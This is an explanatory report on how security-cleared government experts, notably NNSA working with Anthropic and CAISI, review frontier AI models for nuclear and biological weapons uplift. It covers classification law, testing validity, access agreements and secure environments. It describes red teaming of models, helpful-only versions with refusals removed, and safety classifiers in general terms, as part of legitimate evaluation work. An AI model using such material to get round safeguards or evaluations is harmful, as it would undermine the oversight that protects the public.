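# Government review of frontier AI by security-cleared experts: nuclear and biological weapons risk

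## What a cleared review is and which decisions depend on it

A cleared review is an assessment of an AI model by government experts who hold security clearances and may use classified knowledge. Governments and AI companies arrange these reviews because some judgements about a model, above all whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon, depend on classified facts. The law bars nearly everyone from seeing these facts, usually including the engineers who built the model. The main example is the work of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) with the AI company Anthropic.

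When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 has a single paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk. It says that the company runs no internal tests in this area and has relied since February 2024 on a formal partnership with NNSA. Anthropic does not publish the results, and NNSA gives even Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance". The card nonetheless concludes that the model does not reach the company's next danger level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That conclusion is hard for anyone inside or outside the company to judge, because part of the evidence is secret.

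### Thresholds and what follows from crossing one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any current system can do. The abilities that let it debug software or explain a chemistry paper also let it answer questions relevant to weapons, so developers try to decide in advance how much help is too much. A threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards or limits apply. A determination is the formal conclusion that a model does or does not cross a threshold.

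Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July version of the company's voluntary framework, contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. The policy's table of thresholds has no row for nuclear weapons, so it gives no threshold for assessing the results of a nuclear review. The thresholds that Anthropic applied to Opus 4.5 eight months earlier covered nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical and biological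 ones.

Crossing a threshold first brings stronger safeguards. At CB-1, Anthropic commits to keeping at least its "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content), a continual search for prompts that defeat the safeguards, and security measures against theft of the model. Access can also narrow, because the company exempts only some trusted users from the classifiers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, counts the ASL-3 protections among the steps that Anthropic promises to take regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic makes a weaker promise about delay, writing that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer.

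Developers can take these measures because of doubt alone. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help at the ASL-3 level. A cleared reviewer who reports that a danger cannot be ruled out may therefore change a release as much as one who reports a clear danger.

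### Clearance, classification and need to know

Classification is a government's formal decision that disclosing certain information would damage national security. US officials mark such information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how serious they expect the damage to be. Nuclear weapons information has its own legal category, Restricted Data, which is classified from the moment it exists and stays classified unless the government declassifies it.

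A security clearance is a government's judgement, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. To see any particular piece of that information, the holder must also have a "need to know", meaning that an official task requires it. For example, a virologist's clearance does not by itself entitle them to see warhead designs.

Under these rules, reviewers need a clearance and a need to know that fit the subject, so a team that is competent on nuclear weapons may not be authorized to review biological ones. Reviewers also cannot freely explain their findings. If a model's answer alarms a weapons physicist, telling an uncleared engineer why may reveal the secret that made it alarming.

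### The bodies involved

NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. It works with the department's national laboratories, some of which design the weapons.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the name CAISI appears on most of the relevant agreements and tests. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)*, its mission is to lead *unclassified* evaluations, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the named examples, and to coordinate with the Department of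 Energy, the intelligence agencies and others.

CAISI also chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that brings national security experts into model testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health among its founding members in November 2024. The taskforce's remit covers nuclear and biological security, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were participating.

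The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's counterpart to CAISI. It tests whether frontier models have dangerous capabilities or behave unsafely on their own. Anthropic included the institute's findings in the Opus 4.5 system card.

### The five links of the validity argument

Whichever body does the testing, someone has to reason from the test results to a determination. This chain of reasoning, called the validity argument, has five links, and the conclusion is no stronger than the weakest link.

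| Link | What has to hold | Example of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The test samples the right knowledge | The questions cover textbook reactor physics and leave out weapon design |
| Scoring | The graders score the answers correctly | A grader without weapons knowledge passes a fluent wrong answer |
| Capability | The score reflects what the model can do | The model refuses to answer, and the grader counts the refusal as ignorance |
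| Uplift | The capability gives a person real uplift | The model's answer is correct, but a library search yields it just as fast |
| Determination | The uplift warrants the determination | The threshold concerns novices, but everyone in the trial had a doctorate |

Classified knowledge helps most directly with the sampling and scoring links, since a person who knows how weapons work can tell which questions matter and which answers are right. These links are also weak points of AI testing in general. NIST has noted that people often claim more for a system than its test measured. For example, a benchmark measures how accurately a model answers mathematics problems, but people present the result as a measure of mathematical reasoning. The problem is one of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

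The capability link depends heavily on which version of the model the testers receive. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may show only that the refusals work. Testers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version with those refusals removed. For its biological tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran the automated evaluations on several snapshots of the model, some of them helpful-only, and reported the highest score any of them reached. Trials with human participants take longer, so the company ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It then used the automated scores to argue that this snapshot was as capable as the released model, which is a reasonable inference but one a reviewer has to check.

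Uplift is how much better a person does at a dangerous task with the model than with other available resources. The baseline for this comparison varies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes uplift as help beyond what the user already knows, while Anthropic compares its models with what people could achieve using the tools of 2023. In an invented example, 10 novices in 100 complete a task unaided, 30 with the tools of 2023, 45 with everything else available today, and 50 with the model under test. The uplift is then 40, 20 or 5 percentage points, depending on the baseline, so two reviewers can agree on every score and still disagree about the uplift. If the baseline is updated as other models improve, each new model looks nearly harmless as long as its rivals are equally capable. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it counts help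 that people could get elsewhere as uplift from the model.

A test score is also hard to convert into an estimate of uplift. DualChem, the benchmark that FedScoop reported on, came out of a partnership between CAISI and the company Scale AI. It has 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, and the best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% of them correctly. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get. Accuracy is relevant to that, but it doesn't show whether a novice could act on a correct answer or would notice a wrong one.

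The more direct method is a trial in which some people work with the model and others without it. Such trials have their own difficulties, which *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines. Anthropic ran one for Opus 4.5 and wrote that it was not sure how uplift measured in an evaluation translates into the real world. Official US guidance is still unfinished. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft on 24 November, open for comment until 22 February.

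The determination link requires the most judgement. Anthropic separates tests that can rule a capability out from tests that can rule it in. If a model scores too high on a rule-out test, the test can no longer show that the model is below the threshold, but the score doesn't establish that the model has crossed it. In an expert trial, participants scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors with Opus 4.5 than with earlier models, but the plans they produced would still have failed. Anthropic determined that the model did not cross the CBRN-4 threshold, which concerned raising a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. It conceded that the case was less clear than it would have liked, partly because restrictions on access to information limited its understanding of who the threat actors are and what they lack.

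That admission concerns biology, where the company commissions its own tests and publishes many of the scores. Secrecy still weakened the last step of the argument, because a test result cannot show how much a foreign weapons programme would gain from the model. Cleared experts may be able to supply that knowledge even where they add little to the testing.

### Tester, adviser, decision-maker

A cleared body can take on three roles, and how far to trust its result depends on which of them it held.

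A reviewer acting as a tester questions the model, grades the answers and reports the results. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for this. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, they allow government evaluators to test models before release, in classified environments if needed, and developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. A tester can vouch for the sampling, scoring and capability links, but leaves the conclusion to someone else unless its mandate goes further.

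A cleared body that advises on safeguards helps the developer decide what to block or watch for. NNSA has done this in addition to testing. Anthropic acknowledged in its post on nuclear safeguards that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes these risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone. It also described a classifier built with NNSA and the national laboratories to separate worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Even good advice on safeguards does not establish how dangerous the underlying model is. An adviser also has a stake in the safeguard it helped design, which is a reason to have other people test it.

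A decision-maker issues the determination or controls what happens to the model afterwards. For Opus 4.5, that power lay with Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and the 2026 policy leaves it with them. On nuclear matters, they are responsible for the conclusion of an argument whose early steps they cannot inspect. Whoever sets up a review should therefore put in writing whether the cleared body will deliver scores, a view on uplift or a determination, because a company that receives only general guidance may be unable to work out the rest.

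In cybersecurity, the US government has begun to set a classified threshold itself, under Executive Order 14409. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, was taking a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The White House finalised a framework for voluntary testing that month. It had still not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September, so outsiders could not check whether the agencies would only test and advise or would also have a say in a model's release.

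## Which questions need classified knowledge to answer

Judging a model's nuclear knowledge requires classified information about technology, such as how to build a working warhead, and about threats, such as which government wants a weapon and what its programme still lacks. President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, a national security directive on AI from October 2024, required NNSA to build testing infrastructure that could use both. In biology, most of the technical knowledge is public, so the case for a cleared review rests mainly on classified information about threats.

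### Restricted Data and private work

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) names the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as the legal basis for Restricted Data, the category that makes nuclear weapons information secret because of its subject. The Act's definition, reproduced in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. A fuller text on FindLaw excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

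Read literally, the definition of Restricted Data covers much of civil nuclear power, so the system depends on steady declassification. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, the government must continuously review Restricted Data and release what it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The boundary between public and secret information therefore depends on past official decisions, so someone who knows the physics well can still be wrong about where it lies.

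The definition has no exception for private work, so on this reading a physicist who has never seen a secret document can create Restricted Data with a textbook and a computer. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In practice, the Department of Energy treats private work as something it may classify, through an unusually strict procedure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, though *§ 1045.90* lets it omit all details. Until the Secretary decides, the physicist's legal position is unclear, because the Act's definition already seems to cover the work.

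The government tested its power over private work in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a clearance, wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. He had read published material, toured weapons plants with official permission and interviewed people who knew the field. Department of Energy officials concluded that the manuscript contained Restricted Data, and the government sued to stop publication. It argued that a writer could create a secret by combining facts that were each already public.

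Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a construction manual, but he found that it contained important concepts that were not public and that it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. In March 1979 he barred publication while the case continued. That September, with an appeal pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress such work, so the born-secret doctrine remains a serious legal risk, though courts might not uphold it.

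The case also showed how hard it is to debate secret information in public. The two sides' experts disagreed about whether Morland's central idea was already public, and the judge received much of the evidence in secret. Outside readers have similar difficulty assessing a nuclear determination about an AI model.

### Why a company cannot write the answer key

Suppose a developer pays a nuclear engineer without a clearance to write 50 questions on weapon design, with model answers. She can check her answers to the textbook questions against published work. For harder questions, she can leave out the difficult steps, but then the test misses the knowledge that matters most. Or she can work out the answers herself, without being able to tell whether they are right. If an answer is wrong, the test will penalise a model that gets the question right, and if it is correct, she may have put Restricted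 Data on a company laptop.

She cannot just ask an official, either. *§ 1045.22 No comment policy* (2013), in the Code of Federal Regulations, barred people with authorized access from confirming whether secret information that had reached the public was accurate. The department has since replaced that text, but the reason for it still applies, because ten published guesses about a warhead are much less useful to a foreign programme than one that a weapons laboratory has confirmed.

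The company also cannot simply request the official answers. A private organisation can hold Restricted Data under a permit, but *10 CFR Part 1016*, which sets the rules for permit holders, requires it to get its facility approved and protect the data in storage. Its staff would also have to hold clearances and have a need to know. Even a company that met these conditions could not use the data on its ordinary computers or share them with most of its engineers.

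Testing raises the same problem with the model's answers. If a model derives a correct and unpublished design detail, the company's records may contain a secret that nobody at the company can recognise. The regulation on private work refers to information that "persons in the United States" generate, so it is unclear whether a model's output counts. A cautious sponsor would run the most sensitive tests where secret answers are allowed to appear, to avoid having to settle that question.

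### How biology differs

No comparable US law makes information secret simply because it concerns biological weapons. Officials can classify biological information under the president's executive order on classification, but the order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. So if a university virologist discovers how to make a virus spread more easily, that discovery is not automatically classified.

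In 2011 two research teams reported changes that let the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out key details. It changed its position in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full that year. The board could only advise, whereas in the Progressive case the government obtained a court order within weeks.

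Secrecy in biology mainly covers what governments know about attackers and defences. Intelligence agencies classify what they learn about foreign weapons programmes. Officials also classify threat assessments of who could make or use which agents, as well as some defensive research. In 2001, for example, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. A reviewer with access to such work may know things about how a weapon performs that a university microbiologist does not.

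Developers can therefore write biological tests with specialists who have no security clearance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such test. Scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures they had used, inserted realistic mistakes and asked the model to find them. Other experts reviewed the questions, and another group of 12 took the test for comparison with the model. The procedures were not available online, but nobody needed a clearance to write, check or grade the test.

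### Information hazards and tacit knowledge

Knowledge can be dangerous without being classified. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. A test of dangerous capabilities can pose this risk, because its questions show which steps experts consider difficult and its marking guide explains how to get past them.

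Evaluators deal with this by keeping tests private. For one biological test, OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous agents in national security work, and neither published the questions. Keeping tests private also keeps the answers out of later models' training data. The owner of a private test can still show the questions to any outside expert it trusts, but if they contain Restricted Data, it can show them only to people with the right clearance and a need to know.

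Some relevant knowledge is hard to find because it is tacit, meaning that people gain it by doing a task and nobody has written it down. An example is recognising that a cell culture looks wrong before a measurement confirms it. OpenAI's biological tests approximate tacit knowledge with questions that someone outside the field could answer only by finding the right researchers. Related troubleshooting questions have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure. The company thinks that gaps in practical laboratory skill are one of the main obstacles for novices. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives some support to this view, because the cult had money and trained scientists but failed in the early 1990s to make an effective weapon from anthrax or botulinum toxin.

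Nuclear weapons work also depends on tacit knowledge. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed weapons designers and argued in 1995 that the work relies so heavily on experience that a society that stopped doing it could partly lose the ability.

A clearance is a poor guide to a reviewer's ability. It gives access to documents, but judging whether a beginner would succeed with a written plan takes someone who has done similar work. A retired bench scientist without a clearance may judge a biological plan better than a cleared analyst who has never worked in a laboratory. Whoever commissions a review should ask what the reviewers have built or tested, as well as which clearances they hold.

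### What developers admit

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* and *GPT-4.5 System Card*, both from February 2025, report that the company used no US classified information or Restricted Data in its nuclear tests, and that this limited its ability to assess some steps in weapons development. OpenAI added that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the Department of Energy.

The tests were two sets of multiple-choice questions by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One set had 222 questions on nuclear engineering. The other had 87 harder questions that tested expert and tacit knowledge on topics including enrichment, sabotage and improvised nuclear devices. OpenAI's deep research model scored highest on both, with 77% and 74%.

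These scores are weak evidence of how dangerous the models are. OpenAI compared most of its biology scores with those of human experts, but described no such comparison for its nuclear scores. A model could also do well on every unclassified question without knowing the steps where a real weapons programme gets stuck, or do poorly and still know one of them. OpenAI concluded that neither model could meaningfully help develop nuclear or radiological weapons, but repeated that it could judge only what it could test.

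The company also relied on physical obstacles. Fissile material and the equipment to produce it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide. This argument needs no classified knowledge, and it is convincing for a lone amateur. It is less convincing for a government that already has the material but is missing part of a design, or for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and can use sources from hospitals or industry.

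More recent system cards make formal determinations on subjects other than nuclear and radiological risk. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed this risk as a "Research Category", an area that does not yet meet the company's criteria for formal thresholds. If a model did show nuclear or radiological capabilities, the suggested response was to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling". The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under this framework, gave determinations for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, as did the GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026.

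OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company meets new laws on frontier AI, contains a broader version of this admission (OpenAI, 2026). Nuclear weapons development, the company wrote, "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". The framework lists nuclear attacks among the risks it covers, but it defines its two higher tiers of capability through biological and chemical examples. OpenAI promises to keep developing its account of the nuclear threat and to consult national security bodies on how to assess it. Readers who want to know whether a current OpenAI model could help with a nuclear weapon therefore have only a general statement about the limits of testing, whereas in early 2025 they also had scores and a hedged conclusion.

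### Can a model reveal a secret it never saw?

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that this kind of work achieves much. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. In a WIRED article published in October 2025, she criticised Anthropic's assurance that its model Claude would not help anyone build a nuclear weapon, calling it a magic trick and security theatre. According to the institute's summary of her argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a classifier to stop it from revealing them is pointless.

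Her reasoning about the safeguard also applies to the tests. If cleared experts find no secrets in a model that contains none, the result does not show that their questions were thorough, or that the company's safeguards would work on a model that did know something dangerous. A developer that presents such a result as proof that its safeguards worked is claiming too much.

But the argument depends on the model having seen no secrets, which a developer cannot easily establish. During the Progressive case, a researcher found a sensitive report on hydrogen bomb development on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Documents released by mistake can end up online, and so can an amateur's correct guess. Company staff can search training data for classification markings, but they cannot recognise a secret that carries none.

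A model may also infer or assemble a fact that appears in no single document. Morland did this, as did the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, who designed a credible weapon from open sources. Evidence about models comes mainly from biology, where evaluators can publish more. Experts who examined OpenAI's deep research model in 2025 found that it could connect scattered sources and apply the ideas in new ways, but they judged none of its answers both novel and technically feasible.

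OpenAI later tested inference more directly by giving GPT-6 Astra about half the results of an unpublished experiment on mutations in a human protein and asking it to predict the rest. The predictions accounted for roughly 40% of the variation in the withheld results, below the 60% warning level the company had set. The result shows that a model can produce useful information that isn't in its training data. However, the model had closely related data to work from, and predicting one property of a well-studied protein is far easier than designing a weapon.

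When a model makes a new claim about weapon design, an uncleared reader cannot tell whether it is a correct inference or a confident invention. This is the strongest reason to involve cleared reviewers, who can compare the claim with what the government knows and notice when an answer that looks harmless contains the missing step. Anthropic acknowledged that NNSA had to keep some of that knowledge classified even while helping the company build a safeguard.

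Khlaaf is right that a clean result proves little about safeguards. Her premise is weaker as an argument against testing at all, because whether models can infer secrets is an empirical question that cleared experts could investigate. In one hypothetical design, they would write 80 four-option multiple-choice questions with classified answers that do not appear in open sources. A skilled physicist could in principle derive the answers to half of the questions. The rest would ask about arbitrary details that no calculation could reveal, such as which of several equally good designs was chosen. The experts would give the questions to a helpful-only model in a classified environment.

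A model that was only guessing would score about 25% on both the derivable and the arbitrary questions, which would support Khlaaf's view of that particular model. A score of 70% on the derivable questions and 25% on the arbitrary ones would point to inference. High scores on both would suggest that secrets had leaked into the training data. Reviewers would also need a comparison group of uncleared physicists with the same open sources, since a model that only matches them may give an expert little help. Repeating the test on successive models would show whether inference improves with general ability.

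No result like this from NNSA is public. Anthropic has reported that NNSA spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Anthropic's models and then supplied a list of warning signs. Such a list is consistent with either view, because experts can name worrying topics without having seen a model give a dangerous answer.

### Who can answer what

The table below assumes that the developer and the commercial evaluator work without classified information, and that the cleared reviewer is authorized for the subject. Some commercial firms employ cleared staff, and private contractors run the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore for NNSA. But employing cleared staff does not by itself make a firm's test a cleared review. A former weapons designer who joins an evaluation company must still protect the classified information they know, and cannot write it into an unclassified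 test. To use that information, the firm needs government authorization for the specific work and an approved place to do it.

| Question | Developer | Commercial evaluator | Cleared reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model lack the knowledge, or did it refuse to answer? | Yes, with a helpful-only model | Only if the developer provides one | Only if the developer provides one |
| Is this answer about laboratory biology correct? | Usually, with hired specialists | Usually | Usually, but a clearance adds little |
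| Is this answer about nuclear weapon design correct? | Only where published work settles it | Only where published work settles it | Yes, with access to the relevant Restricted Data |
| Does the answer go beyond open sources? | Can search the literature, but cannot tell whether a new claim is true | Same limit as the developer | Yes, by comparing it with both open and secret sources |
| Can a novice follow it? | Yes for biology, with a trial that uses safe substitute tasks | Yes for biology, often with more experience of such trials | Can run a trial on secret material, but only with cleared participants |
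| Does it match a known adversary's gap? | No | No | Yes, with access to current intelligence |
| Does the training data contain nuclear secrets? | Can find marked documents, but not unmarked ones | Rarely sees the data | Yes, if the developer opens the data to a search |
| Do the safeguards catch the dangerous requests? | Yes, for dangers it knows about | Yes, for dangers it knows about | Can add cases that the others would not recognise as dangerous |

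## Arranging access: the mandate, the model and the secure environment

Cleared experts can compare a model's answers with classified information only if they have official authority, access to the model, and a computer system approved for that information. In the United States, presidents and department heads have granted the authority, and companies have provided the models voluntarily.

### What the 2024 memorandum ordered

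President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) divided the work among several agencies. It put the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in charge of unclassified testing before release, including tests for biological and chemical weapons risk. It excluded nuclear risk from the institute's work and assigned that risk to the Department of Energy, acting mainly through NNSA.

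The memorandum directed NNSA to build facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, with automated evaluations and an interface through which human experts could question a model. NNSA also needed the "technical and legal tooling" to move models, including companies' proprietary models, quickly and securely into those facilities. Once a frontier model was available to NNSA at the right classification level, the department had 30 days to complete an initial evaluation. At least once a year, it had to tell the President what the tests had found, whether corrective action was needed, and whether the test methods were adequate. The memorandum did not call for public versions of these reports.

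Counted from 24 October 2024, the main deadlines fell on these dates:

| Deadline | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Department of Energy, mainly through NNSA | Seek to develop rapid testing for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 22 April 2025 | Department of Energy | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model |
| 22 May 2025 | Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, AI Safety Institute | Draw up a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests |
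| 21 July 2025 | Department of Energy | Send the President the first nuclear assessment, and set up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests |

The government had made less progress on classified tests in chemistry and biology. The agencies first had to decide which tests were worth running, with advice from the Department of Homeland Security on whether the proposals were feasible. Their roadmap also had to include safeguards against anyone mistaking the tests for weapons development. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing biological weapons, and a secret government project to check whether an AI model's instructions work could look like a violation.

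All of this testing was voluntary for the companies. NNSA had a deadline for evaluating a model it received, but developers did not have to supply one.

### The repeal of June 2026

President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum's public text does not contain the words "nuclear", "chemical" or "biological", and no provision in it replaces NNSA's testing task.

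Some provisions sound similar but serve other purposes. Trump told the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard testing methods for national security AI. He also called for partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from threats such as distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. These partnerships may include red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Neither provision covers testing whether a member of the public could use a model to build a weapon.

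The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the change said that the old memorandum imposed ideological mandates on the use of AI and encouraged dependence on single vendors. Neither criticism concerns testing AI for nuclear risks, so the task may have been dropped as a side effect of an unrelated dispute. It may instead have survived in secret, since the new memorandum provided for a classified annex by 3 September.

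NNSA's formal partnership with Anthropic was already eight months old when Biden signed the 2024 memorandum, so the agency did not need the memorandum to start testing. The repeal removed a duty, a timetable and an annual report to the President, but did not forbid testing. Readers therefore cannot assume from an NNSA result dated after June 2026 that the agency met the 30-day limit or that anyone reviewed its methods that year.

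### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI deals with the companies, while agencies such as NNSA and the National Security Agency have the classified knowledge. The TRAINS Taskforce was meant to connect them. NIST announced it on 20 November 2024, less than four weeks after the memorandum, to carry out Biden's government-wide approach. Members contribute specialists and facilities, develop tests together, and conduct joint risk assessments and red teaming.

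The memorandum also required other agencies to share their results with CAISI within 30 days of finishing a test, as far as classification allowed, and made CAISI the main contact for telling a developer about a serious danger. Having one main contact is convenient for a company, but a weapons laboratory's finding could lose much of its explanation before it reached the developer, because there were limits on both what CAISI could receive and what it could pass on.

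Access depends on agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the government had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that evaluators from across government may take part and give feedback through TRAINS.

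NIST also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It did not break the total down by subject or say how many evaluations used classified information, so the total is not evidence of 40 reviews by cleared experts. Some coverage made the new agreements sound firmer than they were. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that testing would take place in classified environments, whereas NIST wrote only that the agreements "support" such testing.

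Trump's June repeal left CAISI's mandate in place, because NIST attributes that mandate to the Commerce Secretary. But the repeal removed the directive NIST had cited when it created TRAINS, along with the 2024 rule that other agencies must send CAISI their results.

### How NNSA gained access to Claude

NNSA and Anthropic formally began their partnership in February 2024. NNSA staff started red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet that April, a month after its public release. Axios revealed the work in November in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The pilot programme was due to run until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June.

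Anthropic told Axios that it believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. It had prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traced Anthropic's early lead in defence work partly to a 2013 deal between Amazon and the intelligence agencies that made it possible to put classified material in Amazon's cloud. Anthropic could therefore build on Amazon's years of security work. A developer without such a partner would have to find one or ask the government to host the model.

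A top secret environment is not automatically approved for nuclear weapons data. NNSA (2026) did not announce the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" to process Secret/Restricted Data until 30 June 2026. That cloud was also built with Amazon Web Services. NNSA listed engineering, simulation, data analysis and AI for scientific research among its uses, but did not mention testing commercial models. The earlier pilot may have had a narrower authorization, or its reviewers may have kept Restricted Data out of their questions and checked the answers against it elsewhere. The difference matters for assessing the pilot, because reviewers cannot probe a weapon design as closely if they must leave secrets out of their questions.

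Anthropic's release of either model could not have depended on NNSA's early work, since both were public before the pilot ended. That work was more useful for later models and safeguards. Anthropic did not make the pilot's findings public, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

Testing Claude for dangerous knowledge is easy to confuse with using it as a government tool. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the partnership as an effort to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. Separately, Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, was extending an office version of Claude to about 10,000 staff. That rollout does not show that the laboratory's weapons designers have assessed what Claude could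 teach an outsider.

### Where the model runs

Whoever sets up a review has to decide whether to bring the model to the reviewers or have them send it their questions. In the first arrangement, the company copies the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, into a classified system. Reviewers can then enter secret questions and keep the answers without anyone at the company seeing either.

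Transferring the model to a classified system has several drawbacks. The company gives up sole control of its most valuable asset and has to trust someone else's security. The government or its contractor needs enough specialised chips to run the model, and each new version requires another transfer. A classified system is also cut off from the public internet, so the model cannot search the web as it can for ordinary users. On tasks that depend on finding and combining scattered documents, a low score there may understate what the public product can do.

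In the second arrangement, reviewers query the company's own servers. They can start almost at once, with the latest version of the model and all its tools, but they may ask only unclassified questions. Even these can be revealing, because a company that sees which 200 topics a weapons laboratory chose will learn what the laboratory worries about. The model might also output classified information on a computer that isn't approved to hold it.

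Using both arrangements avoids some of these problems. Reviewers could screen the full product with broad unclassified questions, then move a copy into the classified system for the questions that require secret information. Biden's memorandum called for both classified and unclassified tests, which allowed this approach.

### Which version, and how long before release

A review used to determine a model's capabilities needs the helpful-only version, because testing it shows what someone could obtain by defeating the safeguards or stealing the weights. Testing the publicly released version shows only what an ordinary user can obtain. Anthropic's post on nuclear safeguards describes NNSA staff red teaming "Claude models" without specifying which version they received.

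The 2024 memorandum asked NNSA to test models both without significant changes and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is additional training on selected examples. A foreign weapons programme with stolen weights could also fine-tune a model, so this is a realistic test of the worst case. But if reviewers fine-tuned a model on Restricted Data, it might repeat that data, and the government would have to keep that copy permanently.

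Timing is harder to settle because developers keep changing a model until shortly before release. Anthropic bases its final determination on the candidates for release and on trends across earlier snapshots. Reviewers who receive an early snapshot have more time but may miss later gains in ability, while those who wait for the final one may have only days.

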